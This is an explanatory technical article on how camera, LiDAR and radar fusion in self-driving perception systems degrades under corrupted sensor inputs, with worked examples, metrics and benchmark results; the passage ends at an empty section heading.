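# Robustness of AI perception systems to corrupted sensor inputs: why reliable components do not guarantee a safe system

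## What does a multi-sensor perception system do, and what does it mean for it to be reliable or safe?

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car or other robot that turns sensor data into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are, how large they are and how they are moving. Other software uses that description to choose a path and to steer, accelerate and brake. A multi-sensor perception system uses several kinds of sensor. In cars these are usually cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves). The system combines their data in a process called sensor fusion, and neural networks do much of this in recent designs.

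Designers combine sensors because each kind leaves gaps. A camera records the edges, colour and light needed to tell a cyclist from a signpost. It does not measure distance, which software has to infer from flat images, and those images degrade quickly in darkness. LiDAR measures distance directly to within a few centimetres, day or night, but its points are sparse and carry no colour. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives typical ranges of 50 to 150 metres for LiDAR and 200 to 300 metres for radar. (The paper introduced a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR.) Radar also measures velocity directly, from the Doppler shift of the returning wave. It works well in fog and rain, but its returns are sparser than LiDAR's and locate objects less precisely.

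Differences between sensors show up even on clean data. Caesar and colleagues compared a LiDAR-only detector with a camera-only one and found almost identical overall scores, 30.5 and 30.4 out of 100. But the LiDAR detector scored 68.4 on cars and 1.1 on bicycles, while the camera detector scored 47.8 and 24.5. LiDAR does poorly on bicycles because their thin frames return very few laser points. The camera detector's training had also given extra weight to rare classes, so the sensor does not explain the whole gap. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, concludes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras "aren't enough". Waymo is not a neutral source, since it built its fleet around that view, but very few companies have comparable mileage.

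### One car, 40 metres ahead

Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The example below uses the hardware from KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in 2011 with forward-facing cameras and a roof-mounted LiDAR (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, *Vision meets Robotics*).

Light from the car passes through the camera's lens and a mosaic of colour filters, a sensor chip converts it to electrical signals, and a processor cleans up the resulting image. If the camera has a viewing angle of about 90 degrees and produces an image about 1,400 pixels wide, a car 1.8 metres across is roughly 31 pixels wide at 40 metres and about 28 at 44 metres. Judging depth from a single image is hard because a four-metre difference in distance changes the car's width by only about three pixels.

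The LiDAR sends out a pulse of light and times its return. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. For the car 40 metres away, the 80-metre round trip takes about 0.27 microseconds. KITTI's scanner has 64 beams spread vertically over 26.8 degrees and takes a reading every 0.09 degrees as it spins. At 40 metres, neighbouring points are about 6 centimetres apart horizontally and 30 centimetres apart vertically, which puts roughly 140 points on the back of the car. The nuScenes scanner spreads 32 beams over 40 degrees, so only one or two rows of points would land on the same car.

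Next the system has to establish which points belong to which pixels. This takes calibration, the measurement of where each sensor sits and which way it faces. For KITTI the projection is

y = P · R · T · x

where x is a point in the LiDAR's coordinates, T rotates and shifts it into the camera's coordinates, R corrects for small differences between the cameras, and P turns the result into a pixel position y. Geiger and colleagues recalibrated after every day of recording. The precision matters: if T is wrong by one degree about the vertical axis, every point lands about 12 pixels to the side, more than a third of the width of the car in the image.

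The sensors' measurements must also be aligned in time. On the KITTI vehicle, a contact on the spinning scanner triggers the cameras when the scanner faces forward. The nuScenes cars similarly trigger each camera in turn, but their radars run unsynchronised at 13 readings per second, as *Velocity Driven Vision* (2024) points out. The radar reading closest to an image can be almost 40 milliseconds off, and in that time the approaching car moves about 40 centimetres.

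Neural networks called encoders then convert the image and the point cloud into features, arrays of numbers in which later layers can find patterns. A sensor and the model that processes its data before fusion form a sensing channel. The fusion module combines the channels, and a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, class label and confidence value. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. If the car is at 40.2 metres in one frame and 39.2 metres a tenth of a second later, the tracker can calculate a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The planner then uses that speed to calculate that about four seconds remain to brake or change lane.

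In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) write that each module in this chain depends on the previous one's output being correct, which they call a critical trust assumption. If the detector misses the car, a planner of this kind has no other source of information about the car.

### Where the channels meet

Fusion can happen at different points along the chain. In the table, M₁ and M₂ are the data from two sensors, ⊕ is whatever operation joins them, and the other letters are processing steps. The notation is simplified from *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023).

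| Type | What the module joins | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw data | F(M₁ ⊕ M₂) | Project radar points into the camera image, then run one detector on the result |
| Deep | Hidden features | H(E₁(M₁) ⊕ E₂(M₂)) | Place camera and LiDAR features in a shared grid, then look for cars in the grid |
| Late | Finished outputs | F₁(M₁) ⊕ F₂(M₂) | Find the car in the image and, separately, in the point cloud, then match the two boxes if they overlap enough |
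| Weak | One channel's output and another's data | F(G(M₁) ⊕ M₂) | Find the car in the image, then search only the wedge of LiDAR points that lies behind that image box |

Much of the recent work has been on deep fusion, sometimes called mid-level fusion. The shared grid is usually a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the ground around the vehicle. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says the field relies on it because it suits detection, tracking and planning. The review *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) credits late fusion with modularity and tolerance of partial sensor failure, and says mid-level fusion depends less on exact calibration than early fusion does. These advantages are expected of the designs, but a particular trained network may not have them.

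Papers also use the category names less consistently than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues give the wedge-of-points method as their typical example of weak fusion, while *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) discusses Frustum PointNet, a well-known detector of that kind, under early fusion. *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception* (2022) defines early fusion to include camera features as well as raw pixels. A claim such as "early fusion is fragile" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which systems it covers.

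### What can go wrong with the input

Corruption here means any degradation of sensor data while the system goes on consuming it. The last clause is important, because a sensor that visibly shuts down is a different problem from one that keeps delivering bad data. Six classes cover most of the literature:

- Weather and light: fog, rain, snow, low sun, darkness. Raindrops streak the image and also scatter and absorb laser light, so one shower can degrade two channels together.
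- Sensor damage: a stone cracks the lens, or dirt builds up inside the housing.
- Noise: random errors in pixel values or in the coordinates of LiDAR points.
- Partial or total loss: some of the pixels or points go missing, or all of them do.
- Misalignment: a bumpy road turns the LiDAR slightly on its mount, or one data stream arrives late. Each stream may be perfectly good by itself.
- Deliberate interference: an attacker plants phantom points with a laser, say, or puts up a sticker designed to mislead an image detector. Khan and colleagues found 20 such methods in 48 studies.

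Studies classify corruptions differently. Gao and colleagues sort thirteen corruption patterns into three groups. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, sort 27 into five, one of which concerns oddly shaped or partly hidden objects rather than the sensors. Motion blur is a sensor corruption in the first scheme and a motion corruption in the second. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sort faults by cause. "Active" faults come from damage to the sensor, and "passive" ones come from the environment, such as raindrops on the lens or an oncoming high beam that overwhelms the LiDAR's receiver. This division is probably the most useful to an engineer, because active faults call for a repair, while passive ones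 may pass without one.

### Keeping score

The standard score for object detection is average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence value to each box, and the boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects those boxes have found. On KITTI a car box counts as a match if the volume it shares with the true box is more than 70 per cent of the volume the two cover together. AP is then the mean precision over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, using at each level the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher.

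For example, a detector might output four boxes for a scene with four cars. In order of confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit, so the detector misses one car. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, 0.75 up to three quarters, and 0 beyond that, so AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 40, or about 0.69. In fog, the same detector outputs only a hit, a false alarm and a hit, in that order. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of one quarter, 0.67 up to one half, and 0 beyond that, so AP falls to about 0.42.

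Two simple measures express the damage. The robustness ratio of Gao and colleagues divides the corrupted score by the clean one:

0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

The relative corruption error (RCE) of Dong and colleagues is the share of the clean score that the detector lost:

(0.69 − 0.42) / 0.69 ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent

The two always add up to one for a single score. Names vary between papers. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports the same ratio, the corrupted score divided by the clean score, as a "resilience rate".

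Both measures can mislead because they compare a detector only with itself. A detector that drops from 80 to 48 in fog has a ratio of 0.6, and one that drops from 50 to 40 has a ratio of 0.8, yet the first still scores higher in fog. Reporting the absolute scores alongside the ratio makes this visible. Dong and colleagues also warn that a LiDAR-only model's mean over all corruptions is not directly comparable with that of a camera or fusion model, because they do not apply image noise to the LiDAR-only model.

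Scores from different datasets are not comparable either. On nuScenes, a box matches if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground. The benchmark's mean average precision, or mAP, is an average over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten object classes. Caesar and colleagues chose distance because a slightly misplaced box for a pedestrian may not overlap the true box at all. Researchers make corrupted versions of both datasets, mostly by simulation, and add "-C" to the name. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still tests on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. However, Gao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each built their own KITTI-C, with different corruptions and numbers of severity levels.

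### Reliability and safety

*Engineering a Safer World*, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson's 2011 book on why accidents happen, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The book gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front, even though the brakes are reliable and meet all their requirements.

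Its stronger example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The landing software treated these signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had failed, but the designers had not worked out how the legs and the software would interact. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue more generally that accidents can happen when working components interact in unsafe ways.

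In hindsight, a better specification would have made the lander's landing program both reliable and safe. But writing one requires knowing how the parts will interact, and testing one part against its own requirements does not supply that knowledge. Even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can make its product without interruption while leaking poison. A fail-safe machine, on the other hand, may break down often without hurting anyone. The book concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

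A camera channel might have to detect 99 of every 100 cars within 60 metres in daylight, and the LiDAR channel might have a similar target. Both can pass their tests, and may still pass after the LiDAR has turned by a degree on its mount, because each test measures one channel in its own coordinates.

The literature uses "the system" to mean two things. One is the fused perception output, the list of boxes that the detector or tracker produces, which Gao and colleagues test. The other is the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which Tian and colleagues test by injecting sensor faults into Baidu's Apollo driving software and looking for safety violations. Results for the perception output do not automatically apply to the vehicle's behaviour. A false detection of a car far off to the side may not affect how the vehicle drives, while a short delay in detecting a real car may leave it too little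 distance to brake.

To judge from the reliability of the parts whether a system is likely to cause harm, an engineer must know how errors in single channels affect the fused output and how the fused output affects what happens on the road. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was not clear how problems in individual sensing channels propagate to the final result in different fusion designs. If an engineer has tested each sensor and each model alone and found them all reliable, how much can they conclude about the fused output and the vehicle's behavior?

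## How does an error in one sensor travel through a learned fusion module?

The simplest fusion rule is a weighted average of two measurements, and an error's path through it takes only a few lines to calculate. Suppose a camera channel and a LiDAR channel both estimate the distance to the same car. The camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the LiDAR's 0.5 metres, so roughly two thirds of each channel's errors are smaller than that. If the errors are independent and centre on zero, the most accurate average weights each channel by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

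LiDAR weight = (1 / 0.5²) / (1 / 0.5² + 1 / 2²) = 4 / 4.25 ≈ 0.94

standard deviation of the fused distance = 1 / √4.25 ≈ 0.49 metres

Suppose the car is 40 metres away, the camera is correct, and the LiDAR reads 5 metres too far. The fused distance is 0.06 × 40 + 0.94 × 45, or about 44.7 metres. The 4.7-metre error is almost ten times the system's reported standard deviation. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the planner's estimate of the time to collision is almost half a second too long.

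The fused standard deviation does not depend on the measurements, so it is 0.49 metres whether the two channels agree perfectly or differ by 50 metres. The fused estimate therefore keeps 94 per cent of the error, yet is treated as slightly more certain than the LiDAR reading alone. The arithmetic is correct, but the LiDAR's assumed standard deviation of 0.5 metres applies only when the sensor is working, and this one is faulty.

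Comparing the two readings would be of limited help. Even when both sensors work, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 2.06 metres. A gap of 5 metres is 2.4 times that, and working sensors would produce a gap of at least that size in about 1.5 per cent of readings. At ten independent readings a second, an alarm set at 5 metres would go off falsely every six or seven seconds on average.

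If the camera were wrong by 5 metres instead, the fused distance would change by only 0.3 metres. A small weight reduces the effect of a sensor's errors, but it also limits how much that sensor can correct the other one. Learned fusion has the same trade-off, but it is harder to see because each sensor's influence depends on many parameters and can change from one scene to the next.

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, write a camera-LiDAR detector as a chain of functions, which in simplified form is

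ŷ = H(G(E_C(x_C), E_L(x_L)))

x_C and x_L are the camera and LiDAR data, E_C and E_L are the encoders, G is the fusion module, H is the detection head that outputs boxes, and ŷ is the list of boxes. A corruption of x_L changes the LiDAR features, and the damage to ŷ depends on how G and H process that change. The chain describes deep fusion most directly. In late and weak fusion, the channels merge at different points, and errors propagate differently.

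### Late fusion: a correct box loses its partner

Pang, Morris and Radha (2020), in *CLOCs*, join a camera detector and a LiDAR detector after both have produced their boxes. Their system projects each 3D box from the LiDAR detector onto the image and measures its overlap with each flat box from the camera detector. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For camera box i and LiDAR box j, the fusion network receives four numbers:

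T_ij = (IoU_ij, camera score i, LiDAR score j, distance of box j)

The fusion module gives each pair of detections one new score, and each LiDAR box keeps the highest score among its pairs. The final list can only contain boxes that the LiDAR detector proposed. Pang and colleagues write that late fusion "prunes rather than creates new detections".

Suppose the image is so blurred that the camera detector misses the car at 40 metres, while the LiDAR detector finds it. The LiDAR box then has no matching camera box. CLOCs keeps the box and rescores it, entering −1 for both the IoU and the camera score to distinguish a missing match from a poor one. False alarms are less likely than real cars to have a matching box in the other sensor, so a network trained on clean data will probably learn to give unmatched boxes low scores. If the new score falls below the threshold for reporting an object,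 fusion has removed a correct detection.

In an extreme case, Gao and colleagues removed the camera signal completely, and CLOCs had a robustness ratio of 0 even though its LiDAR data were intact. When they added a shortcut that carries confident LiDAR boxes around the fusion step, the ratio rose by 0.94, so the LiDAR channel had already been detecting the cars. Pang and colleagues had introduced the −1 entries to keep such boxes, but this did not work in Gao and colleagues' test.

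A match can also fail when both detectors are right. With the one-degree calibration error from the earlier example, the projected LiDAR box lands about 12 pixels to the side of a camera box 31 pixels wide. The IoU of two otherwise identical boxes falls from 1 to about 0.44. At two degrees the IoU is about 0.13, and at three degrees the boxes no longer overlap, so the system treats the car as unmatched.

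### Weak fusion: the search starts in the wrong place

In the weak-fusion detector from *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (2017), an image detector draws a box, and a second network searches only the wedge of LiDAR points behind it. The second network therefore depends on the image detector to put the box in the right place.

For the car at 40 metres, the wedge is about 2.6 degrees wide. If rain streaks cause the image detector to place its box one car's width too far to the right, none of the roughly 140 LiDAR points on the back of the car fall inside the wedge. Even if the LiDAR data are perfect, the second network receives only points from the road or a hedge, and it either fits a box to them or finds nothing. If the image detector outputs no box, there is no wedge and therefore no 3D detection, as the paper notes. If the box is too wide, the wedge may contain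 several objects of interest, and the second network, which assumes there is only one, may mix their points together.

Gao and colleagues' results show how much an error's effect depends on its route through the detector. They added random noise to the images and, separately, to the LiDAR points. FConv, a later detector of the wedge type, had a robustness ratio of 0.66 with noisy images and 0.92 with noisy points. EPNet, a deep-fusion detector that enriches LiDAR points with image features, had a ratio of 0.98 with noisy images and 0.71 with noisy points. Noise in pixels and noise in coordinates have no common scale, so neither pair of ratios means much by itself. But both detectors received the same corrupted data, so the reversal must come from the detectors.

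### Deep fusion: bad features spread across the grid

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) places camera and LiDAR features in a shared bird's-eye-view grid. LiDAR measures position, so the network only has to flatten the LiDAR features along the vertical axis. The camera branch has to estimate depth. For each pixel of a downsampled image, it predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the pixel's features at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by the probability. Six cameras produce about two million of these points per frame, and the network pools them into grid cells that are, for instance, 0.4 metres wide.

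The fusion step is short. *SemanticBEVFusion* (2022), which adopts it, gives the formula

F_fused = f_conv(f_cat(F_camera, F_LiDAR))

where f_cat stacks the two sets of features in each cell (concatenation) and f_conv is a series of convolutions. A convolution computes each cell's new value from that cell and its neighbours. Written out for a single cell u, one layer is

F_fused(u) = φ( Σ_v [ W_C(v − u) · F_C(v) + W_L(v − u) · F_L(v) ] + b )

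The sum runs over u and its eight neighbours, W_C and W_L are learned weights, b is a constant, and φ is a simple function that often replaces negative values with zero. If a fault changes the LiDAR features in cell v by Δ, the sum for cell u changes by W_L(v − u) · Δ. The expression has no term that measures whether the LiDAR is working, and the weights are fixed after training. Fixed fusion is still common. *SARFusion* (2026) describes most recent camera-LiDAR methods as using fixed fusion pathways or predefined patterns of interaction.

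An error in one sensor can also erase correct evidence from the other. Suppose the camera contributes +3 to one of the sums and a healthy LiDAR contributes +2, giving 5. If the corrupted LiDAR contributes −4 instead, the sum is −1, which φ turns into 0, and the camera's +3 is lost from that value. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes this kind of effect as corrupted features suppressing valid cues from the remaining sensor.

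Errors also spread sideways. After one convolution with a 3 × 3 window, a fault in one cell can affect 9 cells. After two it can affect 25, and after four 81, a square 3.6 metres across if the cells are 0.4 metres wide. Liu and colleagues use convolutions here because mixing neighbouring cells also lets the network compensate when inaccurate depth estimates leave the camera features slightly out of place. But this mixing can correct only small shifts. If blur makes the camera branch place the car at 44 metres instead of 40, the features land ten cells away, and four convolutions reach only four cells.

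In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) say "feature leakage" occurs when corrupted features enter the shared grid. They distinguish three kinds of damage. Low light shifts the overall statistics of the features, a partial sensor failure damages particular regions of the grid, and corruption of several sensors weakens the cues that separate objects from background.

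Their tests suggest that local faults do less harm than faults that affect the whole grid, at least in BEVFusion. Its mAP fell by about a fifth, from 69.2 to 54.7, when a 90-degree sector of the LiDAR scan was missing, but it fell to 12.1 when they removed most of the LiDAR's beams in all directions. SparseFusion, which combines sparse candidate objects instead of whole grids, lost more than half its mAP with the same sector missing, dropping from 70.5 to 32.4, so a local fault can reduce the score by a much larger share than the share of data lost.

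### Queries and attention: no LiDAR peak, no search

Some detectors examine a limited number of candidate places instead of a whole grid. They represent each candidate by an object query, a list of numbers that collects information about one possible object. In the design that Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *TransFusion*, proposed, the LiDAR features decide where most of these queries go:

1. A network turns the LiDAR features into a heatmap with a score for each place and object class.
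2. The system picks the highest local peaks and creates one query for each.
3. A first layer predicts an initial box for each query from the LiDAR features.
4. A second layer projects the box onto the image and collects image features around it.

The last step uses attention, a weighted sum in which the weights depend on how well each image feature v_j matches the query. Bai and colleagues multiply each attention weight a_j by a mask M_j that shrinks with distance from the centre of the projected box. In simplified form,

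collected features = Σ_j M_j · a_j · v_j, with M_j = exp(−(distance in pixels)² / (σ r²))

where r is the radius of a circle around the projected box and σ is a setting. With σ = 1, a pixel five radii from the centre has a mask value of e⁻²⁵, which is practically zero.

If the LiDAR gets no return from a car, the heatmap has no peak at that location and the system creates no query there. No other query collects image features from that location, even if the car is clearly visible in the image. Thai and colleagues list a score of 0.0 for TransFusion when the LiDAR data are missing. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) attributes the detector's large performance losses under partial LiDAR faults to the same dependence on LiDAR, with images serving only as auxiliary input.

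To reduce this risk, Bai and colleagues compute a second heatmap from combined camera and LiDAR features and average it with the first. A car that scores 0.8 in the combined map and 0 in the LiDAR map then gets 0.4 and may still be selected. This probably helps with small or distant objects that return few points. However, the search still depends on the LiDAR, because the network uses LiDAR features to decide which image features enter the combined map.

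Camera errors have much less effect in TransFusion. When Bai and colleagues set the features of all six images to zero, its mAP fell only from 65.6 to 61.7. A comparison detector that concatenated image and LiDAR features fell from 63.3 to 39.5, far below the 60.0 of a LiDAR-only detector. TransFusion uses image features to refine boxes that already exist, whereas the comparison detector includes them in the input to every later stage.

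Other detectors place their queries without using the sensor data. *ALIGN* (2025) calls this random initialisation and notes that many of the queries end up in the background. Thai and colleagues report that one such detector, CMT, still scores 38.3 without LiDAR, compared with 70.3 on clean data. Query placement may not be the only reason CMT still works without LiDAR, because its training also left out one of the two sensors in half of the samples. LiDAR guidance also improves detection considerably when the LiDAR works. In a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, Bai and colleagues got 60.0 mAP with heatmap queries after 12 rounds of training, but only 46.9 with input-independent queries, even after 36 rounds and with two extra layers.

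### Where errors shrink, and where they disappear from view

Camera-radar fusion gives the clearest example of damping. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two object detectors and three depth estimators, corrupting one sensor at a time. Strong vertical motion blur in the camera reduced the mAP of the detector CRN by 25 per cent, while adding one false radar point for every two original points reduced it by 7 per cent. The difference was larger in depth estimation. For one estimator, even the weakest setting of this blur raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres, while 200 per cent errors in the radar distances raised it only to 2.3 metres.

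Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the systems handle radar. The object detectors usually identify possible objects from the camera data first and keep only the radar points that match them. A learned confidence value then reduces the influence of doubtful points. A false radar point in the middle of an empty lane doesn't match any object from the camera data, so the system discards it.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others, and the chosen blur and radar faults may not be equally severe. The filter also has a clear drawback, because if the camera misses a real car, the radar points from that car have nothing to match either. The system resists bad radar partly because it makes little use of any radar data, just as the weighted average resists camera errors by giving the camera a weight of 0.06.

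Damping can also hide a fault. With all six cameras gone, TransFusion still detects most of what it detected before, so someone who looks only at its output may not notice that it now depends entirely on the LiDAR. Similarly, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reports that a clean LiDAR compensates for missing or corrupted camera features. Designers want this redundancy, but it also means that a good fused score does not prove that both channels work.

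When the fusion module removes a car, it leaves no empty entry in the planner's list of boxes, so the list looks the same as it would if the road were empty.

### Why a bad sensor can be worse than a missing one

Thai and colleagues use the term "corrupted-but-present" for inputs whose shape, timing and calibration are still valid but whose content has degraded. For example, a LiDAR encoder may output an array of 256 numbers for each grid cell in clear weather. In heavy snow the array is the same size, so software checks on its format will still pass.

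An error in one sensor can give the fusion module values unlike any it was trained on, and nothing guarantees how the module will behave on them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Exactness at Inference* with a small network trained to compute x² for x between −1 and 4. Its largest error inside that range was 0.27. Networks of this type compute functions made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely outside the range. A line that continued at the curve's slope at x = 4 would give 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. The network's confidence may not fall as its error grows. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work by Hein and colleagues showing that such networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

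A sensor that sends no data is easier to handle than one that sends corrupted data. Software can often detect the loss, and Bai and colleagues point out that their detector can then switch off the fusion stage and run on LiDAR alone. Absence is also a single condition, so it is easy to include in training, whereas corruption varies so much in type and strength that any training set will contain only some of its forms.

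Corrupted LiDAR data can harm a fusion detector more than missing LiDAR data. MoME, a detector trained to handle sensor failures, sends each query to a camera, LiDAR or combined expert network. In tests by Thai and colleagues, it scored 71.2 on clean data and 42.4 with no LiDAR data, but only 10.8 under simulated crosstalk, in which signals from other LiDARs create false readings. Crosstalk does not always lead to such a low score, since BEVFusion's published average under this corruption is 67.3, although that figure covers five severity levels and MoME's covers only one. Thai and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the false readings may lead MoME to send queries to the wrong experts.

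Losing or corrupting part of a sensor's data can harm a fused model more than losing all of it. Gao and colleagues found that MDANet, which estimates a distance for every pixel, kept a robustness ratio of 0.58 with no camera signal but failed when they removed only some of the pixels. They suggest that the remaining pixels interfered with the estimate. Outside driving, *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that partly corrupted data from radio-frequency tags could harm a fused model more than having no tag data.

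Corrupted data is not always worse than missing data. MoME scored 70.0 with random noise on its LiDAR points, almost as high as on clean data. Missing data is also only easy to handle if the system has some way of doing so. Zhang and colleagues found that the BEVFusion detectors they tested fell to 0.0 mAP without LiDAR, although all the cameras were working. They attribute this partly to training that lets a detector rely too heavily on LiDAR. An array of zeros is also an unfamiliar input if training never included one.

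### Why small errors in the parts can become a large error in the whole

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the size of a change in its output and the size of the change in its input that caused it. The weighted average has a constant of 0.94 with respect to the LiDAR reading, so it cannot enlarge a LiDAR error. Concatenation has a constant of 1 with respect to either set of features, since it copies an error without changing its size. A learned layer can have a much larger constant.

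For one function applied after another, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the rule

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(f)

Ten layers with a constant of 2 could therefore enlarge an error by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Typical errors grow much less, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most, but a limit this high does little to rule out a large error.

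The same reasoning shows what is missing from separate tests of the parts. Let f be an encoder and g everything that comes after it, and let f* and g* be ideal versions that make no errors. Suppose that tests find f to be within ε_f of f*, and g to be within ε_g of g* when g receives ideal features. The error of the whole is then

‖g(f(x)) − g\*(f\*(x))‖ ≤ ‖g(f(x)) − g(f\*(x))‖ + ‖g(f\*(x)) − g\*(f\*(x))‖ ≤ Lip(g) × ε_f + ε_g

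The first term is the encoder's error after it has passed through g, and the second is the error that g adds. If both parts are accurate to 0.01 and Lip(g) is 2, the total error is at most 0.03. If Lip(g) is 1,000, the limit is 10.01, but the test results for the two parts are the same because neither test measures Lip(g). In a corrupted scene, ε_f is also larger than it was in the encoder's clean test.

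Some steps have no finite limit on how much they can amplify an error. If a detector reports every box with a score of at least 0.5, a change from 0.501 to 0.499 removes a car from the list. An arbitrarily small error can also change the result when a detector chooses the highest peaks in a heatmap or discards pairs of boxes that do not overlap. Most detectors include at least one of these steps.

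Engineers can estimate a network's sensitivity and train it to be less sensitive, and both methods are widely studied. But they cannot make every stage insensitive. In the earlier example, four metres of distance made a difference of about three pixels, so a camera channel has to change its distance estimate by more than a metre for each pixel.

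## Why can a fused system do worse than its best sensor alone?

Adding a sensor cannot reduce the information that a system has about a scene. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, give the rule, which for two sensors is

I(Y; X₁, X₂) ≥ I(Y; X₁)

Y is the quantity to predict, X₁ and X₂ are the data from the two sensors, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the data reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality holds even if X₂ is pure noise, because a system can ignore it. But trained fusion models sometimes perform worse than a model that uses only one of the sensors. In Bai and colleagues' tests, for example, a detector that fuses features by concatenation did far worse than a LiDAR-only detector when the image features were missing.

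Such results don't contradict the inequality, which concerns the best possible use of the data. A trained model applies one particular function to the data, learned because it worked on the training set. Snow changes the LiDAR data, and the best function for the new data may be very different from the one running in the car.

### A channel outside its context gains influence

Researchers encountered this problem in speech recognition long before they built fusion modules for cars. In *Robust Sensor Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro (1998) studied systems that combine a microphone with a camera pointed at the speaker's lips. They call it "catastrophic fusion" when the combined system does worse than one of its modules alone. They argue that each module relies on assumptions about its surroundings and tends to have more influence on the joint decision when those assumptions are wrong.

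Their simplest model has two equally likely words. For each word, each module stores a prototype μ, the measurement it would make if there were no noise. The system picks the word with the smallest value of

‖x_a − μ_a‖² / σ_a² + ‖x_v − μ_v‖² / σ_v²

where x_a and x_v are the audio and video measurements and σ_a and σ_v are the noise levels that the designer expects. The influence of the video on this sum is its gradient, 2(x_v − μ_v) / σ_v², which gets larger as the measurement moves away from the prototype.

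Suppose each measurement is a single number, the prototypes are 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, and both noise levels are 1. The speaker says the first word and the microphone reads 0.2. The audio evidence for the second word is 0.2² − 0.8² = −0.6, which correctly favours the first. But a hand covers the speaker's mouth, and the video module reads 10. The video evidence for the second word is 10² − 9² = 19, so the system picks the wrong word. A reading of 10 is very implausible for either word, but the rule cannot represent that, and it treats the reading being slightly closer to 1 than to 0 as overwhelming evidence for the second word. The evidence grows as the reading becomes less plausible, reaching 199 at a reading of 100.

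Movellan and Mineiro estimate the noise level from each new measurement instead of fixing it in advance, so a reading far from every prototype implies a noisy channel. This replaces each squared distance with its logarithm. In the example, the video evidence becomes ln(100 / 81), or 0.21, and the audio evidence becomes ln(0.04 / 0.64), or −2.77, so the system picks the right word. The video evidence approaches zero as the video reading moves further from the prototypes.

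The tests of both rules used 96 recorded utterances from 12 people saying the digits one to four. The modules were trained on clean recordings, and in the tests a grey patch covered part of the image. With clean audio alone, the system recognised 95.8 per cent of the digits, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Share of image covered | Video alone (%) | Clean audio + video, standard rule (%) | Clean audio + video, revised rule (%) |
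|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| 20% | 54.2 | 89.6 | 96.9 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 81.3 | 93.8 |
| 100% | 25.0 | 61.5 | 93.8 |

When the image was fully covered, the standard rule failed to recognise more than a third of the digits that the audio module could recognise by itself. Fusion was already harmful when a fifth of the image was covered, even though the video module still did much better than guessing. Movellan and Mineiro had tuned the video module's weight for the best performance and arrived at 0.18, but this low weight did not prevent the harm, because a small weight offers little protection against evidence that can grow without limit.

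Their conclusion that the revised rule avoids catastrophic fusion is a little too strong. With a fifth of the image covered, the revised system's video module alone recognised 62.5 per cent of the digits, but adding an audio signal with heavy car noise cut this to 41.7 per cent. The sample is also small, so each utterance accounts for about one percentage point.

The analysis does not apply directly to learned detectors, because they do not measure distances to prototypes. But the small network of Rocha and colleagues had a related weakness, because its output could also keep growing as its inputs became more unusual.

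### Clean data does not settle the weights

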